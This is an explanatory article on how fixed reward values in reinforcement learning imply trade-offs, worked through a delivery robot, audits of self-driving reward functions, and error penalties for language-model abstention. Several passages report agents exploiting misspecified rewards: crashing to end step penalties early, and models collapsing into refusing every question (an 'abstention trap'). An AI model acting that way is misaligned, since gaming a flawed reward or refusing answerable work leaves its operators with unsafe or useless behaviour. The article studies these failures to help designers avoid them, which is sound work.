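# Fixed reward values in reinforcement learning and the trade-offs they force between objectives

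## Rewards, returns and what the numbers mean

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trying actions and receiving a number, the reward, after each one. The rule that produces the reward is called the reward function. A designer who wants a robot to deliver parcels without hitting anyone has to express that goal in numbers, say +1 for a delivery and -50 for a collision, and the agent learns whatever behaviour collects the most reward. These numbers also determine how many deliveries make up for a collision, whether or not the designer considered this.

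### The basic model

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action, the environment moves to a next state (often partly by chance), and the reward function returns a number. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions: for each state it gives either one action or a set of probabilities over several. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards discounted. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, a paper on how to measure the difference between two reward functions, define it in the standard way, which comes to

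G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

where R is the reward function, sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, and γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts for 0.9 if it comes one step later and for about 0.35 if it comes ten steps later.

The same policy can produce many different runs, so its score is its expected return, the average of the returns from those runs. An optimal policy has an expected return at least as high as any other policy's. The average doesn't show how much the returns vary. Course notes from Dublin City University describe an action that gives a reward of +100 or -100 with equal chance. Its expected reward is 0, the same as for an action that always gives 0, but a designer may well want to avoid the -100 no matter what.

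The running example from here on is a delivery robot. At each step it either makes one trip or stays idle. A trip that delivers earns +1, a trip that ends in a collision earns -50, and a step spent idle earns 0. After either kind of trip the robot goes back to its base and chooses again, without end. (How reliable a trip must be before these numbers favour driving over idling is a calculation for the next section.)

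### The reward hypothesis

The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" is well described as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) credit the statement to Sutton and Michael Littman, and note that people in the field often assume reward is general enough for their purposes. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues set out to find exactly what the hypothesis requires of a goal, rather than to affirm or refute it, and show that those requirements are axioms about preference.

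The hypothesis refers only to a scalar signal. Designers often add two further restrictions without noticing, and it helps to distinguish all three.

"Scalar" means that the reward is a single number. Deliveries and collisions are therefore measured on the same scale, and enough deliveries can always outweigh a collision. "Markov" means that the number depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. The robot's tenth collision therefore carries the same penalty as its first, unless the designer adds a collision counter to the state. "Fixed" here means that the reward is scalar and Markov, and that its values also stay the same over time. If the penalty for a collision is 50 on the first day, it is still 50 a year later, however the robot has behaved in between. Someone could accept Sutton's hypothesis and still reject fixed rewards, for instance by letting the single number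 depend on the whole history.

Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps the objectives separate instead of combining them into a scalar reward. As *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* describes it, each reward is a vector with one entry per objective. Suppose that over 1,000 steps a fast policy makes 900 deliveries and has 6 collisions, a careful policy makes 700 and has 1, and a clumsy policy makes 650 and has 3. The careful policy beats the clumsy one on both counts, but neither the fast nor the careful policy beats the other on both. These two form the Pareto front, the set of policies that can't be improved on one objective without losing on another. A weighted sum of the objectives, also called linear scalarisation, ranks them. With a weight of 1 on deliveries and -50 on collisions, the careful policy scores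 650 and the fast one 600. With a collision weight of -30, the fast policy wins, 720 to 670. The robot's reward function is a weighted sum of this kind, with weights fixed in advance.

### Scaling and shifting

Multiplying every reward by the same positive constant multiplies every expected return by that constant, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. A robot with rewards of +2, 0 and -100 therefore has the same task as the robot above. In an example from Dublin City University's notes, a machine that receives plus or minus one million for good and bad events and zero otherwise behaves no differently from a machine that receives plus or minus one. A negative constant reverses the ranking. Skalse and colleagues use this to show that reward functions with similar values can rank policies very differently. If a designer shrinks a reward function until all its values are close to zero and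 then flips the signs, the two versions are almost identical numerically but rank every pair of policies in opposite ways.

Adding a constant c to every reward in a task that never ends doesn't change how policies rank. Every return changes by c + γc + γ²c + …, which is c/(1 − γ), whatever the agent does. With γ = 0.9 and c = -7, the return of every policy falls by 70.

This no longer holds in an episodic task, where a run can stop early. For example, suppose the robot's working day has ten steps, a collision ends the day at once, and every honest trip that day would succeed. We leave out discounting to keep the sums simple, and subtract 7 from each reward.

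| Policy | Steps in the run | Original return | Return after subtracting 7 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver on every step | 10 | 10 | -60 |
| Stay idle all day | 10 | 0 | -70 |
| Crash on the first trip | 1 | -50 | -57 |

The best policy is now to crash straight away. The gaps between +1, 0 and -50 haven't changed, but each further step lowers the return by 7 on average before anything good or bad happens, and a collision is the quickest way to stop those losses.

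Adding a positive constant to every reward can make an agent put off finishing its task. Suppose a robot has one parcel to deliver, and its run ends when it delivers. It gets 1 for delivering and 0 for each step it waits. If every reward goes up by 1, the robot gets 2 for delivering immediately but 10 for waiting ten steps.

Subtracting 7 from "every" reward changes the order because the designer has left out the steps after a run ends. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, model the end of a run as a terminal state that leads only to itself and gives a reward of 0 forever. In this model, an episodic task is an unending one with a hidden reward value, the zero after the end. Subtracting 7 for each of the crashed robot's nine missing steps as well lowers its return to -120 and restores the original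 order.

Designers of driving simulators run into this directly. In most of the environments that Farama Foundation's *Rewards* documents, the reward is a speed term minus a collision term:

R = a (v − v_min)/(v_max − v_min) − b · collision

with v the car's speed, and a and b two coefficients. The page justifies squeezing rewards into the range from 0 to 1 on the ground that scaling and shifting leave the optimal policy unchanged, and adds that normalised rewards also help deep reinforcement learning in practice. It then forbids negative rewards, because they may encourage the agent to cause a collision and end the episode early rather than risk a negative return. Those two remarks do not sit together. If shifting never mattered, nobody would need the ban. The claim about shifting is true of runs of equal length, and the ban is a sensible precaution for runs that a crash can cut short.

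Moving the lowest reward from -b up to 0 changes the trade-off between speed and safety, not just the units. Driving at minimum speed used to earn nothing and now earns b per step before rescaling, and a crash forfeits that amount for every step that would have followed. This probably pushes the car in the direction its designers want. The simulator's parking task breaks the rule because its reward is minus the distance to the parking spot, minus b for a collision, and so can never be above zero. If a collision ends the episode in that task, b has to be larger than the distance penalties the car would otherwise collect in order to deter collisions.

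### Two reward values and three

Humphrys (1997) observed that the relative sizes of rewards matter only when there are at least three of them. The observation comes from *Action selection methods using reinforcement learning*, a Cambridge doctoral thesis about choosing between conflicting goals at run time.

Suppose a task never ends and gives a reward of r after a good event and a lower reward of s otherwise. The value of an action is cr + ds, where c is the total discount weight of the steps that bring r, and d is the total for the steps that bring s. (If outcomes are random, c and d are averages.) If another action has weights e and f, its value is er + fs. Both pairs of weights add up to 1 + γ + γ² + …, so the difference between the two values is (c − e)(r − s). Since r is greater than s, the better action is the one that brings more of the good event after discounting, so an agent with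 rewards of 10 and 9 should act exactly like one with rewards of 10 and 0.

The proof requires the weights to add up to the same total for every action. The totals can differ when episodes vary in length, and the zero reward after an episode ends then again acts as an extra reward value. An episodic task designed with two reward values may therefore in effect have three.

The argument fails with three values r₁ > r₂ > r₃. Humphrys's online appendix, *3-reward (or more) reward functions*, shows this with two actions. Action *a* brings the worst reward for four steps, then the best reward on the fifth. Action *b* brings the middle reward on all five steps. Both bring the middle reward on every later step, so those steps cancel out when the two returns are compared.

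Humphrys leaves the values as symbols. If the worst, middle and best rewards are 0, 1 and 5, and γ = 0.9, the first five steps of *b* are worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656, or about 4.10. Those of *a* are worth 0.656 × 5, or 3.28, because the only nonzero reward comes on the fifth step, so *b* is better. If the best reward is 10 instead of 5, *a* is worth 6.56 and becomes the optimal action, even though the outcomes are still ranked in the same order.

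With the other two rewards set to 0 and 1, the switch comes when the best reward passes about 6.24. In general, the choice depends on the ratio of the two gaps between rewards, (r₁ − r₂)/(r₂ − r₃). Action *a* is better when this ratio exceeds (1 + γ + γ² + γ³)/γ⁴, which is about 5.24 here. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant or adding a constant to all of them does not change the ratio, so it is the part of a three-value reward function that does not depend on the choice of units or zero point.

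For the delivery robot, a delivery is worth 1 more than idling, and a collision is worth 50 less. Changing the collision reward from -50 to -10 keeps the three outcomes in the same order but gives the robot a different task. The size of a penalty alone is a poor guide to its severity. The Dublin City University notes give the example of a -100 penalty, which looks severe but is a small punishment if most rewards are +1,000.

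### Potential-based shaping

Designers often want to add rewards along the way, because an agent that hears nothing until the parcel arrives may take very long to learn. Extra rewards can alter the task. Potential-based shaping is a way of adding them that does not. The designer chooses a potential function Φ, which gives every state a number, and replaces the reward with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

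so that a move to a state of higher potential usually earns a bonus and a move back costs something. In the definition that Skalse and colleagues give, Φ has to be 0 at terminal states. They credit Andrew Ng and colleagues with the proof, in 1999, that this change always preserves the set of optimal policies.

The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) to the return. The second step, after discounting, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), so the two Φ(s₁) terms cancel. By the end of the run, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends on where the robot started and not on what it did.

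For example, suppose a robot moves one cell at a time along a corridor, with γ = 0.9 and a potential of 1 in one cell and 2 in the next cell towards the customer. The reward for moving forward is 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8. The reward for moving back is 0.9 × 1 − 2 = -1.1, or -0.99 after discounting, so the round trip totals -0.19. Standing still in the first cell for two steps gives -0.1 and then -0.09, which also totals -0.19, so the robot gains nothing by moving back and forth.

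Adding a constant c to every reward in an unending task is a case of shaping in which every state has potential Φ = −c/(1 − γ). A terminal state must have potential 0, so this Φ cannot be used in an episodic task. The table above shows a specific case of this failure.

Skalse and colleagues show that, in a given finite environment where the agent can reach every state, two reward functions rank all policies the same way if and only if they differ only by some combination of positive scaling, potential-based shaping, and moving reward among an action's possible next states without changing its expected reward. If one trip in a hundred ends in a collision, the robot's expected reward for a trip is 0.99 − 0.50 = 0.49. A designer could instead give a flat reward of 0.49 for setting out, regardless of the outcome, without changing the ranking of any policies. This equivalence holds only while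 the collision rate stays the same. If the rate rises to one in twenty, a trip has an expected reward of −1.55 under the original rewards, so the robot does better by staying idle, but under the flat reward it still does better by setting out.

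## Reading off the trades a reward function implies

A designer can work out which trades a reward function implies before training an agent, by comparing the returns of whole runs. Looking at individual reward values isn't enough, because the agent maximises the return of a whole run, which also depends on step penalties, time limits and discounting.

1. List the outcomes that matter, including the one where the agent does nothing.
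2. Write down a typical run for each outcome and add up its rewards.
3. Choose a default run, usually the one where the agent does nothing, and express every other return as a gain or loss relative to it. Dividing a loss by a gain gives an exchange rate, the number of good runs that make up for one bad run.
4. Find the probability of success at which a gamble between the good run and the bad run has the same expected return as the default. This is the indifference point.
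5. Compare both numbers with what the designer, and the people the agent could hurt, would accept.

With G for the return of each run, the indifference point is

p = (G_default − G_bad) / (G_good − G_bad)

For the delivery robot, a run can be a single step, so the returns equal the rewards (+1 for a delivery, -50 for a collision and 0 for idling), and fifty deliveries offset one collision. The indifference point is a 50/51 chance of delivery, or about 98%, so driving beats idling whenever the collision risk per trip is below 1/51, just under 2%. At a risk of 1/51, a firm whose robots make 1,000 trips a day would have about 20 collisions a day, and the reward function would give its fleet the same expected return as one that never left the base. Most people would reject that trade. It is an example of a misaligned equivalence, a trade that the reward function scores as even but that the designer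 or those affected would refuse.

The odds of success at the indifference point, p/(1 − p), are 50 to 1, the same as the exchange rate. For any three rewards, these odds are the inverse of the ratio of gaps used in Humphrys's example.

The 2% threshold only determines whether to drive at all. To choose between two ways of driving, the designer needs to know how many extra deliveries one policy makes for each extra collision. The fast policy from the previous section made 200 more deliveries than the careful one and had 5 more collisions, which is 40 extra deliveries per extra collision. The fast policy therefore earns more total reward if the collision penalty is below 40, above which the careful policy earns more.

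Discounting changes the relative weight of outcomes that come at different times. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward 100 steps away is multiplied by 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so a collision then offsets about 18 deliveries made now, instead of 50. Suppose the robot can skip a brake check to make an extra delivery now, but doing so raises the collision risk on one trip 100 steps later. Without discounting, skipping the check increases expected return if it adds less than 2.0 percentage points to that risk. With discounting, the limit rises to about 5.4 points. The threshold for a single trip stays at 1/51, because the delivery or collision comes in the same step as the decision.

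### The audit applied to driving

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, audited published research in this way. They collected 19 publications that used reinforcement learning for autonomous driving and chose 10 for close study. Only one of the 10 fully described its reward function, discount rate, time step and rules for ending a run, so the team wrote to the researchers for the missing details. They could score 9 of the 10 reward functions, but not the last, because collisions appeared to be impossible in its task.

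Knox and colleagues' first test compares a run in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it stays parked. They presume that any appropriate set of stakeholders would rather leave the car parked, but 7 of the 9 reward functions give the crash a higher return. The table shows three of those seven, followed by the two that passed.

| Driving task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive safely |
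|---|---|---|---|
| Town streets, CARLA simulator's reward | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout, Chen and colleagues | 601.5 | -50 | 1,225 |
| Town streets, CIRL | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Intersection, Isele and colleagues | -10.1 | -1 | 0.8 |
| Crowded streets, LeTS-Drive | -2,342 | -120 | -31.4 |

The reward function published with CARLA, a driving simulator, gives 1 for each metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 for a collision that causes total damage. Knox and colleagues assume that the crashing car also leaves its lane, which subtracts another 2, so about two metres of driving offset the whole accident. At the roundabout, a car at the best speed earns 5 every tenth of a second, so 0.2 seconds of driving offset the collision penalty of 10. Adding up what the car earns over a whole trip shows that these penalties are too small.

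For the two reward functions that passed, the next step is to ask how safe driving must be before it scores better than parking. Knox and colleagues solve

G(parked) = p G(arrive) + (1 − p) G(crash)

for p, and convert the answer into a distance:

km per collision = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × length of a successful trip in km

The fraction p/(1 − p) is the number of successful trips per crash, and the 0.5 is the half trip the car completes before crashing.

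In the intersection task, the car loses 0.01 every 0.2 seconds, gains 1 for reaching the other side and loses 10 for a collision. Knox and colleagues assume that a crossing is about 20 metres long and takes 4 seconds, and that a parked car waits out the 20-second limit. With time penalties included, a successful crossing scores 0.8, a collision −10.1 and parking −1. Driving and parking score equally when the probability of a successful crossing is p = (−1 + 10.1)/(0.8 + 10.1), or 0.835, which is about five successful crossings per collision. Driving therefore scores better than parking if the car averages more than about 110 metres between collisions.

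The LeTS-Drive reward function is stricter, with an indifference point of 0.9617 and 1.02 km per collision. (Knox and colleagues' appendix prints a crash return of -515.71 for it, which fits neither the reward formula nor their own indifference point. The value of -2,342 in the table fits both.)

For a human benchmark, they took the rate of police-reported collisions among American drivers aged 16 and 17, and multiplied it by 37 to estimate the rate when those drivers are drunk. None of the 9 reward functions required safer driving than a drunk teenager's. Even the strictest would reward a car more for driving than for parking if it crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager. Their estimate for the teenager must therefore be around 2,000 km per collision. To require the car at the intersection to drive that safely, a designer would have to raise the collision penalty from 10 to about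 180,000.

These figures rest on rough assumptions. Knox and colleagues assume that every crash happens at the halfway point, that the car otherwise drives without avoidable penalties, and that a trip is 1 km long where a publication gives too little information to estimate its length. They expect that other reasonable choices would not change the overall result. One of the 9 reward functions was for a racing game, which they exempt from real-world safety standards. The human figures also cover all kinds of ordinary driving, whereas the two tasks that passed the first test consist of short trips through difficult spots, where collisions per kilometre should be higher. That might explain part of the gap, but the gap is a factor of 2,000, so the estimates could be far off without changing the conclusion.

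The threshold also depends on the time limit. The intersection task has a second version, in which obstacles block the car's view and the limit is 60 seconds. The total penalty for staying parked is then 3 instead of 1. If a crossing still takes 4 seconds, the threshold falls to one collision every 47 metres. Driving can therefore score better than staying parked at a higher collision rate, even though the car can see less and the collision penalty is the same.

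Knox and colleagues also leave out discounting. They consider this correct when specifying a task with a definite end, although nearly all the publications used discounting in training. CIRL, for example, uses a discount factor of 0.9 per tenth of a second, so its penalty of 100 for hitting another vehicle ten seconds from now counts for less than 0.003 against speed rewards earned now.

One argument for keeping collision penalties low is that an untrained agent crashes often, and under a heavy penalty it may correctly learn that its driving isn't good enough, stay parked and never improve. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start from a better policy or use explicit reward shaping. They add that the penalty needed to discourage crashes without stopping the car depends on how well the car currently drives, so a penalty that suits a beginner becomes too lenient as the agent improves.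 In their view, the true reward function describes the task and shouldn't depend on the agent's skill. A designer can still begin training with a low collision weight and raise it to its true value. This answers the argument in principle, but Knox and colleagues did not train a car this way, and they leave showing that it works to future research.

The problem seems largely to persist in later driving rewards, at least up to 2024. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found that many researchers still use a single hand-chosen collision penalty, which usually treats a slow bump and a fast collision with a pedestrian alike. Some of the reward functions they reviewed account for severity by making the penalty depend on speed or on what the car hits. They call for a framework for validating rewards.

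It also repeats a warning from Knox and colleagues that a car stuck behind an obstacle, like the robot in the previous section, may crash to escape further step penalties. At the roundabout, the car loses 0.1 for every tenth of a second it waits, so after ten seconds it has lost 10, the same as the collision penalty.

### When a language model should answer

The same calculation applies to a language model that can either answer a question or say that it doesn't know. Suppose it scores +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and -k for an error. If its answer is correct with probability p, the expected score is p − k(1 − p), which is above zero when

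p > k/(1 + k)

With k = 1, the model should answer when it is more than 50% confident. The threshold rises to 90% with k = 9 and to 50/51 (about 98%) with k = 50, which is the same threshold as the delivery robot's.

With no penalty for errors (k = 0), the model should always guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this is one reason models confidently state plausible falsehoods. If a test gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the model believes. A random guess at someone's birthday has an expected score of about 1/365, which is better than the zero for abstaining. With a penalty of 1 for errors, the same guess would score about -0.99 on average. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit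 for "I don't know".

Kalai and colleagues propose that a test state a confidence threshold t in its instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) for an error, which is the formula above solved for k. A threshold of 75% gives a penalty of 3 (the paper misprints it as 2). Some school and university entrance exams have used similar penalties. Ideally, the penalty would reflect the harm an error is likely to cause, but Kalai and colleagues consider this impractical because the harm depends on the question, application and user. They prefer an openly stated threshold, even an arbitrary one, because a single model could then do best at every threshold by changing how often it answers.

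Models may not respond to a stated penalty for errors. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 models that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for an error and that they could abstain. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and still got more than 10% wrong, even when the penalty justified answering only at 99% confidence or higher. The models they name, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi-K2, date from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

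### Training with error penalties

Mohamadi and colleagues had more success when they built the penalty into the training reward. They trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on logic puzzles with different penalties. With no penalty, the model got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. With penalties of 1, 2 or 5, errors fell below 2%, and the model abstained on 5 to 10% of easy puzzles and 60 to 95% of hard ones. With a penalty of 20, it abstained on everything.

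A larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, was also trained on competition mathematics problems, and the results are detailed enough to compare the trades the models made with those their rewards implied. The figures are percentages of all problems, and some are derived from the others by subtraction.

| Penalty for an error | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6 | 11.4 | about 0 |
| 1 | 87.6 | 6.25 | about 6 |
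| 10 | about 63 | 2.75 | 34.4 |

Raising the penalty for an error from 0 to 1 removed about five errors for each correct answer lost. Raising it from 1 to 10 lost about seven correct answers for each error avoided. The second increase is worthwhile if an error is ten times as bad as a correct answer is good. Someone who would give up only five correct answers to avoid an error would be better off with the model trained with a penalty of 1.

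*TruthRL* (2025) gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and -1 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above one half. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) moves this threshold by varying the reward for abstaining. In its experiments, moderate rewards for abstaining cut wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models.

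The threshold describes the best policy under the reward function, but training may not produce that policy. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), a model receives 1 for a correct answer or an expression of uncertainty and 0 for an error. The indifference point is then 100%, so a model that is never quite certain should always abstain. But after training, Qwen3-8B abstained on only 55.2% of questions in one test and 27.5% in another. The paper's explanation is that keeping the correct answers and abstaining when unsure raises the reward with the least change to the model's original behaviour. This outcome is useful, but the reward values alone are not enough to predict it.

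Training can also make a model abstain too often. *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap", in which fixed rewards for the three outcomes push a model into refusing before it has explored enough correct answers. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical account of this in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*. If a model answers with probability a, the training signal that changes this probability is proportional to a(1 − a), which is 0.25 when a is 0.5 but about 0.0001 when a is 0.0001. Training usually includes a second term that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour, but Che and colleagues show that this pull shrinks by the same factor, so very little can restore answering once the model has almost stopped.

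When a model would lose points on average by answering every question, refusing them all raises its average reward to 0 but makes it useless. Penalties on hard questions also make the model less likely to answer easy ones, because the same parameters control both. In the mathematical model, a policy with a separate adjustable value for each question does not collapse into refusing everything.

Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with 500 questions that it could usually answer. Within ten training steps, the model's median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less. When forced to answer, it was still right 94 to 97% of the time. The collapse did not occur when the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions and left the rest of the training unchanged. In a single run, a 7B model also collapsed within ten steps and recovered only after more than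 6,000.

Che and colleagues deliberately mixed the training questions so that answering everything would lose points. That condition alone doesn't guarantee a collapse. Answering every mathematics problem would also have lost points at Mohamadi and colleagues' penalty of 10, yet their model answered about two thirds of them. One difference is that Che and colleagues made the model choose between answering and refusing at the first word. They did not test freely written refusals.

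The training algorithm can also change the effective penalty. A common method, GRPO, samples a group of responses to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose seven of eight responses abstain and one answers. If the answer is correct, its reward of 1 becomes about +2.65. If it is wrong, a penalty of 4.5 becomes about -2.65, and so would a penalty of 100. When answers are this rare, the penalty is effectively 1, and the threshold for answering falls from 82% to 50%.

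Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, identify a related problem at the other extreme. Their reward is 1 − τ for a correct answer, −τ for an error and 0 for abstaining. This is the same scoring rule after rescaling, with its threshold at τ. If every response in a group is an answer, changing τ shifts all their rewards by the same amount, and subtracting the group's average removes the change. The model can learn from the threshold only when a group contains both answers and abstentions. They tried four versions of reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B and did not establish a consistent gain from any of the changes.

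Both teams got better results by taking the decision to abstain out of the model's training. Che and colleagues had the model answer every question and report its confidence. They rewarded correct answers and accurate confidence, and applied the threshold only afterwards. On the 1.5B model, the share of questions answered rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%.

Terven and colleagues left the original model unchanged and trained a separate selector to judge whether each answer was correct. They compared it with a filter based on the original model's confidence, averaging the results over thresholds of 65% and 85%. On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, the selector let through answers to 30.9% of questions, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong. The confidence filter let through answers to 20.2% of questions, and 23.0% of those were wrong.

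The selector did less well on a second set of questions, NQ-Open, where it scored below a system that always abstains. At a threshold of 85%, abstaining is the better choice if more than 15% of answers are wrong. There, 33.8% of the selector's answers were graded wrong, although it answered only 4.3% of the questions and the automatic grading rejected some valid answers. Terven and colleagues had adjusted its confidence estimates using TriviaQA and did not readjust them for NQ-Open.

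## Choosing fixed values and the errors to expect

A designer can also use the indifference point formula in reverse, asking people what collision risk they would accept and solving for the penalty. Designers can also price outcomes in money, set one very large penalty, sort states into tiers, or adjust the numbers until the agent behaves well.

### Asking people which gambles they would accept

The units and zero point of reward are arbitrary, so the designer of the delivery robot can set two of its three values freely, say 1 for a delivery and 0 for idling. The value of a collision then depends on how much risk people would accept. If they would just accept a trip that succeeds with probability p and otherwise ends in a collision, a collision should be worth −p/(1 − p), the same formula as for the error penalties above. For example, tolerating at most one collision in 5,001 trips implies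 a value of −5,000.

Setting the value of each further outcome takes one more question. Suppose an on-time delivery is worth 1 and no trip is worth 0, and people consider a late delivery exactly as good as a lottery with a 60% chance of an on-time delivery and a 40% chance of no trip. The late delivery is then worth 0.6. This implies that five late deliveries are worth three on-time ones, and people who reject that trade should revisit one of their answers.

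The method sets the trade-off explicitly, but it requires people to judge very small probabilities. An answer of 99.9% gives a collision penalty of 999 and an answer of 99.99% gives 9,999, and few people have a firm sense of the difference. Frequencies are probably easier to judge. For a fleet that makes 1,000 trips a day, the two answers correspond to one collision a day and one every ten days.

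How to trade off objectives also depends on whom you ask. Knox and colleagues list passengers, taxi companies, manufacturers, regulators, pedestrians, cyclists and nearby residents among those with a stake in a self-driving car's behavior, and the weight each deserves may vary by region and manufacturer. They suggest either writing several reward functions or adding this context to what the agent observes. They found no research on measuring how well a reward function fits the interests of such a group.

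### Pricing outcomes in money

Knox and colleagues also propose measuring the reward for driving in money. Fuel, repairs and wear already have prices, so the designer doesn't need a separate gamble for each, and other people can check the figures.

How much a collision costs relative to a delivery depends on whose costs the designer counts. Suppose a delivery earns $4 of profit. If the designer counts only the firm's $200 repair to the robot, a collision costs as much as 50 deliveries earn. If the designer also counts medical care, lost wages and suffering for the person hit, and the average cost of a collision rises to $20,000, it costs as much as 5,000 deliveries earn. The higher figure includes a dollar value for suffering, which somebody has to choose because there is no invoice for it.

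The checks that Knox and colleagues recommend for any reward function include looking for missing outcomes and for outcomes counted twice. The agent will be indifferent to any outcome that has no assigned value. A firm that subtracts both a penalty for an injury and the compensation it pays for that injury from the reward may be penalizing the robot twice for the same harm.

### Setting a very large penalty

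With a collision reward of -5,000, the robot should drive only if the risk of a collision per trip is below 1/5,001, or about 0.02%. The firm may want this from a finished robot, but a learner that still crashes on 5% of its trips would average 0.95 − 250 = -249.05 per trip, so it does best by staying idle. It would have to cut its crash rate by a factor of 250 before driving scored better than staying idle, so the designer may need to start training with a lower penalty, as in the driving example above.

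Some designers want no failures at all and hope that a large enough penalty will prevent them. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) work out when this succeeds. They use the term viability kernel for the set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever. From any state outside the kernel, every policy eventually fails. For example, a car heading for a wall too fast to stop in time is already outside the kernel before it crashes.

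They then compare two problems. In one, the agent maximises its return subject to never failing. In the other, it may fail, but a failure incurs a penalty p. Their theorem gives a finite threshold p* above which the two problems have the same solutions, so every optimal policy under the penalty is safe and earns as much as any safe policy can. In theory, raising the penalty further does no harm.

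The theorem requires bounded rewards and deterministic dynamics, meaning that the same action in the same state always has the same result. It also needs an upper limit T on how many steps an agent can put off a failure that it can no longer avoid. With discrete time steps, the threshold is

p* = [R_U (1 − γ^(T+1))/(1 − γ) + (R_out − R_in)/γ − V_min] / γ^T

Here R_U is the highest reward per step in a doomed state, R_out is the highest reward for an action that does not lead into the kernel, and R_in is the lowest reward for one that does. V_min is the return of the best safe policy from the worst state in the kernel. The term in square brackets bounds what the agent could gain by giving up on safety. Dividing by γ^T makes up for discounting, because the penalty may arrive T steps late.

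A longer delay requires a much larger penalty. In one of the examples, a robot on a shelf earns 1 per unit of time while it falls off and -1 while it drives along the shelf to a resting place at the far end. With the settings that Massiani and colleagues use, the penalty has to exceed about 4.4 if the fall takes one unit of time, and about 295 if it takes five.

The penalty needed also depends on the discount rate. Shortening the agent's time horizon to a fifth raises the penalty for the short fall from 4.4 to about 59. Lengthening the horizon tenfold also raises it, to about 5.4, because the agent then gives more weight to the reward lost in driving to the resting place. Massiani and colleagues advise penalising the earliest state from which failure is certain, so that the penalty arrives sooner.

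The threshold also depends on the other rewards. In one simulation, a satellite had to reach a stable orbit without crashing or drifting out of radio range. When the only reward was 1 for being in the target orbit, any penalty above zero was enough. When the satellite earned 1 for being near the right altitude, whatever its speed, the threshold was 111, because the satellite could collect rewards on paths that were bound to fail. When it instead lost 1 for moving fast and a further amount for using its thruster, the threshold was 136. A penalty copied from one task to another may therefore be far too small, even if the failure is the same.

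Designers rarely know the quantities in the formula. A penalty far above the threshold can hinder exploration and cause numerical problems in training, so Massiani and colleagues recommend the smallest one that suffices. It is still unknown whether any finite penalty guarantees safety when a neural network represents the policy. Penalties can still work well in that setting, and Massiani and colleagues cite a benchmark in which simple penalty methods met the safety constraints and outperformed algorithms built for constrained problems.

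The theorem doesn't cover the delivery robot because any trip can end in a collision by chance. The robot's only risk-free policy is to stay idle, and a high enough penalty will make it do so. Massiani and colleagues expect their result to extend to random environments in which some policy can avoid failure whatever happens. If no such policy exists, they suggest setting a limit on the risk instead.

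A penalty is a poor way to enforce a limit of that kind. Suppose every trip has a 1% collision risk, and the firm will accept one collision per 1,000 steps, so the robot should drive on a tenth of its steps. If the penalty is below 99, the robot earns most by always driving, and if it is above 99, the robot earns most by never driving. At exactly 99, driving and idling tie, so the policy the firm wants is optimal, but so is every other mixture of the two, including driving on every step. Massiani and colleagues show the same problem in a two-action example, where the only penalty that makes the desired policy optimal also makes every other policy optimal.

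### Sorting states into tiers

Tiers avoid having to agree on an exact exchange rate. In *Tiered Reward*, Zhou, Raman and colleagues (2022) consider tasks in which a run ends at a goal or an obstacle, and all other states are background. One policy dominates another if, by every time step, it is at least as likely to have reached a goal and no more likely to have hit an obstacle, and it is strictly better on at least one of these counts at some time step. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy dominates it.

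Putting the three rewards in the right order does not guarantee a policy that no other policy dominates. Zhou and colleagues sampled 1,000 reward functions for a small grid with a goal and a lava pit, all with the lava reward below the background reward and the background reward below the goal reward. For 90.5% of these functions, another policy dominated the optimal one.

One example gives -1 for lava, -0.9 for each background step and 0 for the goal, with γ = 0.9. Wandering forever is then worth -0.9/(1 − 0.9) = -9, so falling into the lava is a cheap way out. To prevent this, the construction requires

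r_obstacle < r_background/(1 − γ) < r_goal

The middle term is the return from staying in the background forever. Under this condition, reaching the goal one step later always lowers a run's return, and hitting an obstacle one step later always raises it. A policy that dominates another therefore has a higher return, so no policy can dominate the one with the highest return. The proof uses no information about how actions lead from state to state, so the same values work in any environment that the designer can divide into these three groups.

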